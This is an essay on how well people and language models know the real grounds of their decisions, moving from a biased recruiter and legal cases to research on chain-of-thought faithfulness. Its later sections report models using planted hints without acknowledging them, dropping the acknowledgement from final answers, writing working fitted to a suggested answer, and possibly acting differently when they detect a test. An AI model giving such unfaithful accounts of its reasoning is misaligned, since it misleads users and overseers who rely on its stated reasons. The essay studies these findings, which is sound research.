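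In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Hugo Mercier and two of the psychologists who discovered choice blindness tested whether people judge their own arguments more critically when they think the arguments are someone else's. People solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. The experimenters later showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. Of the people who didn't notice that the argument was their own, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong.

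If Mercier and Sperber are right, the recruiter might gain little from discovering her reason and keeping it to herself. She could decide that the drivers would respect a man more and leave it at that. A colleague would ask what evidence she had, but can't do so while her reason is hidden. She may say instead that Adam has the right experience, and the colleague may point out that Helen has more. But if experience wasn't her reason, she will probably look for another argument.

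Even a false reason can constrain the recruiter later. Mercier and Sperber think that people who give a reason also commit themselves to being guided by similar reasons in future. If the recruiter has praised Adam's experience, she will find it awkward to dismiss Helen's. If she does, her colleagues may start to distrust what she tells them.

In *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, Winokur argues that people reason together more efficiently if they know their own attitudes better than others do, and in a way that others can't. In Winokur's example, Maya wants to convince Roman that climate change threatens human civilisation. If Roman knew Maya's mind as well as she did, he might persuade her that she already agreed with him, and she would see nothing to argue about. Even if he was honest, they might have to compare their evidence about what Maya believes before discussing the climate.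 This would slow them down, and they might never settle it.

Winokur's argument is about knowing what one believes, and the recruiter knows that she wants to hire Adam. But not knowing *why* she wants to could cause similar delays. If a colleague suspects that she prefers men and she denies it, they may have to go through years of her decisions before they can return to discussing Adam.

The colleagues could discuss Adam instead of her state of mind. Winokur accepts that people can argue about the world without mentioning their own attitudes. If the colleagues can say enough about Adam's record to reach a decision, the hidden reason she likes him may not matter, but it does matter if they treat her liking as evidence. Suppose a second interviewer also likes Adam and can't say why. Two independent impressions would be better evidence than one, but if both interviewers are responding to his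 sex, the second impression adds nothing.

### Is the recruiter responsible?

The philosopher Neil Levy defends what he calls the *consciousness thesis*. As Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, explains, this is the view that someone is morally responsible for an action only if she is conscious of the facts that make it good or bad, or of what she takes those facts to be. She needn't be thinking about them. It is enough that the information is influencing what she does and that she could recall it easily, given a wide range of ordinary cues and without a leading question. (Levy thinks that luck prevents anyone from ever being truly responsible, so he offers this only as a necessary condition.)

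Levy's argument relies on the theory that when information becomes conscious, it becomes available to many systems in the brain. A person can then check it against her values and other beliefs, which she can't do if it stays unconscious. Levy concludes that what she does because of unconscious information doesn't express her outlook and isn't under the kind of control that responsibility requires. He applies this to Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who was acquitted after driving 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home in 1987, apparently while sleepwalking, and stabbing his mother-in-law to death.

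Levy reaches a similar verdict about the people who assessed the police chiefs. They could check their stated criterion against their values, and it seemed fine, but they couldn't check the preference for men that had produced it. He thinks the recruiter's decision is sexist but she isn't directly responsible for its sexism.

The recruiter is much less like Parks than this suggests. Levy thinks that unconscious processes make behaviour rigid, but the recruiter's preference seems quite flexible, since it can make use of whatever qualifications a man has. Levy could reply that it is flexible only about means. In his post *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, he argues that unconscious biases fail to respond to whole classes of reasons, and that this failure explains what is wrong with the resulting actions. The recruiter's preference may adapt to any set of qualifications and still be unaffected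 by the company's report about its managers.

T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith defend a rival view, though Smith notes that Scanlon has since changed his account in several ways. Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) holds that people are responsible for whatever reflects their evaluative judgements, meaning judgements about what counts in favour of what. It makes sense to ask someone to justify her contempt for somebody, even if she has never thought about it, but not to justify her height. Smith describes a person who sincerely believes in equality but finds herself treating someone's race as a reason not to hire him. Smith thinks we can still demand a justification from her, because a person's avowed beliefs don't settle what she regards as a reason.

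The recruiter is in almost exactly this person's position. On Smith's view, she is answerable for preferring Adam because he is a man, and not knowing that this was her reason is not a complete defence. Her ignorance may still affect how harshly we should criticise her.

But Smith doesn't hold people responsible for everything in their minds that affects what they do. She exempts genuine phobias and obsessive-compulsive disorder, because she thinks they aren't related to the person's judgements in the right way. The philosopher David Shoemaker, whom she is answering, thinks that some attitudes belong to a person's character even if they don't rest on such judgements. For example, a mother may still care about a son who has become a serial killer. Smith replies that the mother's love responds to their shared history, but admits she can't prove this about every case.

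Much therefore depends on whether the recruiter's preference is a judgement or more like a phobia. We granted at the start that Adam's sex is her reason, which makes Smith's conclusion much easier to accept. Levy would be wary of granting this. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, he suspects that people imagine someone with an unconscious bias as having an unconscious *belief*, and so find her more responsible than they should. If the recruiter merely associates men with warehouses, Smith may have to excuse her too.

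If she does take his sex to count in his favour, the consciousness thesis has an uncomfortable result. It would also excuse a second recruiter with the same hidden reason who, on learning of it, would shrug and say that men are better at this sort of thing, because she wasn't conscious of her reason either. Yet her decision seems to express her outlook perfectly, as Booth's does in Ladner's example, where he kills for a fame he doesn't know he wants. Levy's point about control still applies, since neither recruiter could check her reason when she decided.

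Awareness also comes in degrees. *Implicit Bias, Moods, and Moral Responsibility* argues that people are often partly aware of their biases, much as they are of their moods, even if they can't articulate them, and are therefore partly responsible for them. The recruiter might have noticed that she felt less at ease with the women she interviewed, and she could have wondered about this even though she couldn't have said what it meant.

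Levy and Smith should agree that she is responsible if, after her employer shows her the figures, she refuses to fix her criteria in advance. By refusing, she consciously takes the risk of treating women unfairly. Levy can hold her responsible for taking that risk even if she is still unaware of her bias when she makes her next decision.

### Inarticulate hunches

An institution may have good reasons to require even someone with reliable judgement to state her grounds, whether or not it would blame her for her mistakes. The US Supreme Court case *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) shows why. In 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with decades of experience, noticed two men in the street. They didn't look right to him, though he couldn't say exactly what had first caught his eye. He kept watching and saw them take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in total. He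 suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them and a third man they had met, patted down their clothes, and found guns on two of the three men.

The Court upheld the search, but it held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that would justify a search to a reasonable person, and it refused to let officers rely on "inarticulate hunches".

Suppose that a detective's hunches are right nine times out of ten. If a court simply trusted him, one in ten of the people he searched on a hunch would have been searched by mistake and given no reason they could dispute. The court would also have to tell him apart from a colleague who is usually wrong, since both would say that the man didn't look right. A good record would help with that, but it wouldn't show whether this particular hunch was right. A hatchery can rely on workers who sort chicks by sex without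 being able to explain how, because it can count their mistakes and, unlike a court, doesn't owe an explanation to those affected by its decisions.

The requirement has a serious weakness because it concerns whether the facts would justify a search, not whether the officer acted on them. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Court held that officers who have seen a traffic offence may stop the car whatever their real motive. So an officer who stops a driver because of the driver's race can still give a good reason, the traffic offence, much as the recruiter can cite Adam's experience.

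Comparing decisions can reveal what a stated reason hides. New York police officers used to record their reasons for each stop on a form, often by ticking a box marked "furtive movements". A federal judge relied partly on statistics from 4.4 million stops when she ruled in 2013 that the city was violating people's rights.

Hunches can still be useful when reasons must be stated. McFadden's hunch made him keep watching until he had facts he could state. The recruiter could use her liking for Adam similarly, by ringing his former employers to find out whether he is as good as he seems. She would have to ring Helen's former employers too, to be fair to her.

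## What do a language model's stated reasons reveal about its grounds?

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, one word or part of a word at a time. People ask these programs for medical advice, computer code and help with hiring, and often for the reasons behind the answers. Unlike Detective McFadden, who couldn't say exactly what had first caught his eye, a language model can nearly always produce a fluent justification. But that justification doesn't establish what the answer was based on, just as a traffic offence doesn't establish why an officer stopped a particular driver.

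Suppose a student gives a model a multiple-choice question about chemistry. Many recent models write out some working, called the *chain of thought*, before giving an answer such as "C". If the student then asks how the model reached that answer, it writes an explanation. Both texts are distinct from the computation that produces the answer, in which the model converts everything written so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers to choose the next word.

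A model's chain of thought is part of the text it processes to produce its answer, so it can affect that answer. An explanation written after the answer cannot affect it, though the explanation may still be true. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reports what produced its answer.

A model's chain of thought sometimes makes no difference to its answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, report that when researchers cut chains short or inserted mistakes into them, the answer often stayed the same. But Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, cite a proof that models which write out intermediate steps can solve a larger class of problems than models which must answer in one step. Even when the chain helps, it may not help because of its meaning. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language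 Models Reason*, cites an experiment in which invalid reasoning improved performance on certain tasks.

### Models that use a hint without mentioning it

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions and counted how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives the rate as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief. When training led models to exploit hints more often, Chen and colleagues found that the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, so these figures describe old systems.

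Young used the same six kinds of hint on twelve models released up to early 2026, all of which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each hint in turn. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought openly depended on the hint:

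| What the added text claimed | Share of switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key had revealed this answer | 79.4% |

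The overall rate was about 70%, and individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. Young worded the hints more explicitly than Chen did, so these rates don't show that models have become more faithful since Chen's study. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 39% in Chen's and 75% in Young's.

The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A second method, which began by searching for telltale words, gave 97% for the professor hint instead of 54%. A model that writes "the professor thinks it's C, but let me work it out" and then argues for C has mentioned the professor but hasn't given his opinion as its reason. A switched answer also doesn't always prove that the hint made the difference, since an unsure model may change its answer after any change in the question's wording.

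The models acknowledged the hints about graders and stolen answer keys most often, and the hint about their own supposed earlier answer least often. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps models have learned to comment on whatever looks irregular. If so, the chain of thought is more likely to reveal a hint that looks improper than one that looks innocent, even if both have the same effect.

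Young searched the models' chains of thought and final answers for words suggesting that the model had acknowledged the hint. About 87.5% of the chains contained such words, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. "Suppress" is a strong word, since the instructions told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask them to explain how they reached it. Still, users often see only the final answer, and they usually won't learn about the hint from it.

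Faithfulness differs from *monitorability*, which is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour from what it writes. A chain of thought could omit a lot and still reveal a plan to cheat. Conversely, Meek and colleagues, whom Young cites, found that a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves key factors out of its reasoning, and that monitorability varies sharply between model families.

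### An omission or a false account?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affects a huge computation. Similarly, a driver who says she braked because of a cyclist hasn't misreported her reason by not mentioning the dry road.

They gave hints to three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful by the usual standard. They then applied other tests to these chains, including one that replaced the whole chain with three dots to see if the answer changed. The answer changed in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. So some chains that didn't mention the hint still affected the answer.

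They also had the models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of several chains would mention the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for one model, which they take as a sign that the model was leaving things out for lack of space. But if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the figure would still be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, and a user who read one chain would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For the other two models the figure stayed below 50%, and for hints in tags or visual marks, more attempts hardly raised it.

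Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence a model's answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for C, which then leads it to answer C. This resembles the case of Frank, whose bias against women made him believe that Arno typed faster than Maureen. The argument helped to produce the answer, so citing it isn't simply false. But if the model would have argued just as readily for B had the professor preferred B, we learn little from the argument about why the model chose C.

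In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, but tracing the model's internal computation indicated that it had got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different result, the working changed to fit. When the calculation instead used the square root of 0.64, which the model could work out, a wrong suggestion didn't change the answer.

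In the cosine case, the chain of thought presents 0.8 as support for the answer 4, but the model got the 0.8 from the 4. It therefore misstates the model's grounds as well as omitting them, and anyone who used the working to check the answer would only be comparing the answer with a number derived from it.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The same researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95 without writing out any steps. They found two processes running in parallel inside the model. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other calculated from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. If the estimate is off by no more than five, 95 is the only number that fits both results.

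When asked how it had got the answer 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it justifies the answer, but the model had not used it. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and separately developed its own way of adding. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves in much the same way, by giving an account that a stranger could have given.

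Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by a method like turning a clock hand. On a dial with ten positions, for example, moving 9 places forward from 6 brings you to 5.

We can sometimes test a model's stated method without looking inside the model. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that models struggle with addition because they look only one digit ahead when deciding whether to carry. For example, 143 + 255 is 398, while 147 + 255 is 402. In both sums the tens digits add up to 9, so a model that writes the hundreds digit first and looks no further than the tens can't tell whether to begin with 3 or 4. Someone who carried from right to left would have no special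 difficulty with the second sum. If a model's stated method is to carry from right to left, but it keeps making mistakes on sums like the second, we have reason to doubt that it uses that method.

### Reporting weights that the model has learned

Models can also describe themselves correctly. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices for 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth, who was buying a flat. They gave each customer random preferences about five features, such as a strong liking for space and a dislike of high ceilings. They trained the models on 50 choices by each customer but never showed them the preferences.

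The models learned to choose as the customers would. The researchers then asked them how heavily they were weighing each feature, in separate conversations where they couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their choices. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights inferred from their choices. Reports from versions of the models without this training were almost unrelated to those weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what a typical buyer would want.

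Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the customers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Nobody had deliberately instilled the preferences behind the models' choices for new customers, but reports about those choices also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. These figures are close to those that Morris found for people choosing homes, but the comparison is rough because Morris averaged a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the customers' features. Both models date from 2024.

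Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose small flats for Macbeth may also have made it more likely to write that Macbeth wants a small flat, without the report depending on whatever produces the choices. The report would be true, but the model would be like the driver who repeats her instructor's account of why she brakes at a certain corner. Researchers could test this by altering the internal states that control the model's choices, without retraining it, and checking whether its reports change to match. If it kept reporting the old preferences, it would have no access to the ones it was now using.

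### Reading what a model does not write

Researchers can also look for a model's grounds in its internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to identify the representations a model is ready to put into words at each point in its processing, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues call these representations the J-space. In an example from Anthropic, where the work was done, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent.

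The J-space isn't involved in most of what the model does, such as producing fluent grammar. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. This suggests that the model has some content it could state but doesn't, like the driver's unspoken thought about the cars behind her, and other content that guides what it writes without ever being ready to be stated, like the rule that makes English speakers say "old purple house".

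The work was inspired by the theory of consciousness that Levy relied on. Two of that theory's leading defenders discuss the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). But a ground can be available for use and report whether or not anything about it is conscious, so answering the question about reasons doesn't require answering theirs first.

Being ready to write "France" is also different from being ready to write "I said Paris because the question was about France". The first concerns what the model represents, and the second concerns what role that representation plays. Researchers have to intervene on the representation to discover its role. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal representation of Texas became active before the model answered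 "Austin". When the researchers suppressed it and put in a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement should have made no difference if the Texas representation had merely accompanied the answer.

Such experiments take a lot of work for every question, which explains the appeal of *natural language autoencoders*, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. They start with two copies of a model. The first, the verbaliser, receives the list of numbers that makes up an internal state and writes a short description of it in English. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction comes close to the original. The researchers score the result by comparing its error with the error of always guessing the average state:

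score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of guessing the average)

A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and for three versions of Claude the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can earn a high score without explaining anything. Suppose the verbaliser writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to identify the state, the description would score just as high with the second part missing or false.

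In the researchers' own tests, removing true claims about the original text from the descriptions worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones did, which looks encouraging. But removing a false claim that was close to the subject also did more harm than removing one that was far from it, as we would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right topic and not to whether it is true. The rate of invented details also didn't fall during training.

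This criticism is right about what the score measures. It is a weaker objection to the researchers' main examples, which they also checked in other ways, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. In one case, the descriptions indicated that a model writing a couplet planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the internal state from both versions, and used the difference to alter the model's actual state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which is evidence that the state affected the choice of rhyme.

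Descriptions of a model's states are harder to assess when nobody knows what to check them against. If a description indicates that a model believes it is being tested, researchers can make the test more realistic and see whether the description changes. It does change, but it might also do so if the state only tracked how artificial the text looks. Similarly, when the researchers changed a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalised", the model's choices changed. They may have altered a belief, a record of the instructions or just an inclination towards certain answers. Interventions can show that a state affects what a model does, but showing that the state is a reason requires a further argument.

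### Does a language model reason at all?

If language models don't reason, it is misleading to ask for their reasons. Højer gives an argument for this conclusion, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To reason is to think about something logically and systematically.
2. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. It learns to do this by matching patterns in existing text, and nothing in that process enforces logic.
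3. So when its output looks logical, this reflects regularities in the text it learned from.
4. So it doesn't reason.

Højer prefers to say that models perform "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data rather than the sense of reaching a conclusion on the basis of premises. He proposes measuring how well a model conforms to a rule such as modus ponens. Given "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained", the model should assign "the streets are wet" a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. It should also give nearly the same answer if we reword the premises without changing their logic. But he thinks that doing well on both measures would show only that the model's output was stable.

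The second step leaves out part of how developers train reasoning models. Kempt and Lavie describe later stages in which people rank a model's solutions, or a program checks whether its answers or reasoning steps are correct. These stages reward the model for being right, not only for resembling existing text. This training doesn't guarantee consistency, but a course in logic doesn't guarantee it either, and people reason even though they get a fair number of simple arguments wrong.

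The last step is doubtful too, because it moves from a description of the mechanism to a conclusion about reasoning. One could reply that we explain reasoning by its content. When we explain why someone thinks the streets are wet, we mention the rain, not her nerve cells. In the same way, we can say that the model answered "Austin" because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. This explanation isn't made false by the fact that the model's states also determine the probabilities of words.

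But content alone doesn't make something a reason. The visual system also has states about how far away things are, and Ludwig and Munroe deny that it infers anything. The reply also needs evidence that the states have the content we attribute to them. Otherwise we could claim to explain any output by inventing an argument for it. The Dallas experiment provides some evidence. If the model's internal state represents Texas and the model uses it to find a capital, then replacing it with a representation of California should make the model answer "Sacramento", and it did.

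Kempt and Lavie give another argument that language models reason. They argue that a program is reasoning when it imitates people thinking aloud, tests the steps it has written and corrects them, though its reasoning is limited and fragile because it has no experience of the world. This is plausible when correcting a written step changes the answer. It is much less plausible in the cosine example, where the model took the answer first and wrote steps to fit it. So even if models can reason in writing, we can't tell from the writing alone whether they have done so.

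### Are the hint and the sum reasons or causes?

The test that distinguished the tennis player's stroke from her blink also applies to a language model, because it doesn't require the model to state its reasons. We can change the facts and see whether the model's answer changes with them in a way that serves a purpose.

An expert's opinion is some evidence about the right answer, so the professor hint could be a reason to choose C. Young's professors were always wrong, but a bad reason could still be the model's reason. Perhaps, though, the phrase "Stanford professor" merely makes a model more likely to write whichever letter comes next. To find out, we could keep the phrase but add that the professor was looking at a different question, or that he gets nine out of ten of these questions wrong, so that his opinion no longer supports C. If the model stops following him, its answer depends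 on what the hint is evidence for. If it still follows him, the hint is more like the ball that makes the player blink.

Unlike the others, Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the chosen wrong answer to position A. An answer's position in a list is no evidence that it is correct, so if a model picks an answer because it comes first, position is only a cause of the choice, as it was for the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right.

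The addition passes the test easily. If we change either number, the estimate and the final digit change with it, and together they support the answer. But whatever the tennis player's visual system uses to work out the distance of the ball passes too. The estimate of 92 seems similar, because the model's explanation makes no use of it. It would look more like the model's own ground if it were in the J-space, where the model could report it or use it for something else, such as saying whether the sum was more than 90. If it only helps to produce "95", it is the same kind of process as the visual system's calculation of distance.

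Both the hint and the addition explain the answer, so they are explanatory reasons. Whether either could be a *motivating* reason also depends on whether the model has a purpose. The man disposed to turn on radios adjusts what he does to the facts but sees no point in doing it, whereas the player is trying to win. Developers reward models for correct answers, but it doesn't follow that a model cares about being correct or takes anything to count in favour of an answer. Someone who thinks a purpose is just a stable tendency to bring something about in varied circumstances can say that some models have purposes, and so can have reasons. Someone who thinks a purpose requires wanting something will say that the hint is a cause that works rather like a reason. The experiments don't show which of them is right, because both would predict the same answers.

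### What transparency can mean

Suppose the company with the warehouse gives the applications to a language model, which recommends Adam over Helen and writes that he has more relevant experience. People who want such a system to be transparent could be asking for several different things.

They might want the model to state its grounds truthfully. That would be most useful to Helen, who could then dispute them. Plunkett's results suggest that training can make such statements more accurate, at least for simple preferences. But nobody can tell whether a particular statement is accurate from its fluency.

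Requiring the model to use only grounds that it can state would also have a drawback. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, trained some models to predict people's preferences from explicit criteria and others directly from the texts people had judged. The models trained directly on the texts predicted better in all seven fields, from mathematics to humour. Explicit criteria captured at least 85% of what could be predicted for code, mathematics, journalism and law, but less for creative writing and peer review. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the rest is tacit knowledge. Still, a company that allowed only stated criteria might lose something like the recruiter's ability to notice that Adam listens well.

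Transparency might instead mean that other people can read the model's grounds. Engineers could look for a state that distinguishes men's applications from women's, alter it, and see whether the recommendation changes. This test doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but Helen can't do it herself and would have to trust the engineers' report. Šekrst and Geld suggest that such reports separate the identification of a state from any claim about what it does, and mark the claim as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervention.

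Finally, the company could test the model's behaviour by resubmitting Adam's application under a woman's name, as an employer might do with a recruiter. The test works better on a model, because a recruiter may remember the first application or guess what the test is for. The company can give the model the same application a thousand times, changing only the name and starting afresh each time. It could then estimate how much the name matters to the model's response to this particular application, which it could never do for a recruiter's view of Adam.

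A model may behave differently if its internal states represent the applications as part of a test. The company can also vary only the features it thinks of. If the model is reacting to Helen's postcode, changing only her name will not reveal that. A chain of thought that mentions long journeys to work, or an internal state that responds to addresses, could give the company a reason to vary the postcode next, even if neither is reliable enough to establish what the recommendation was based on.
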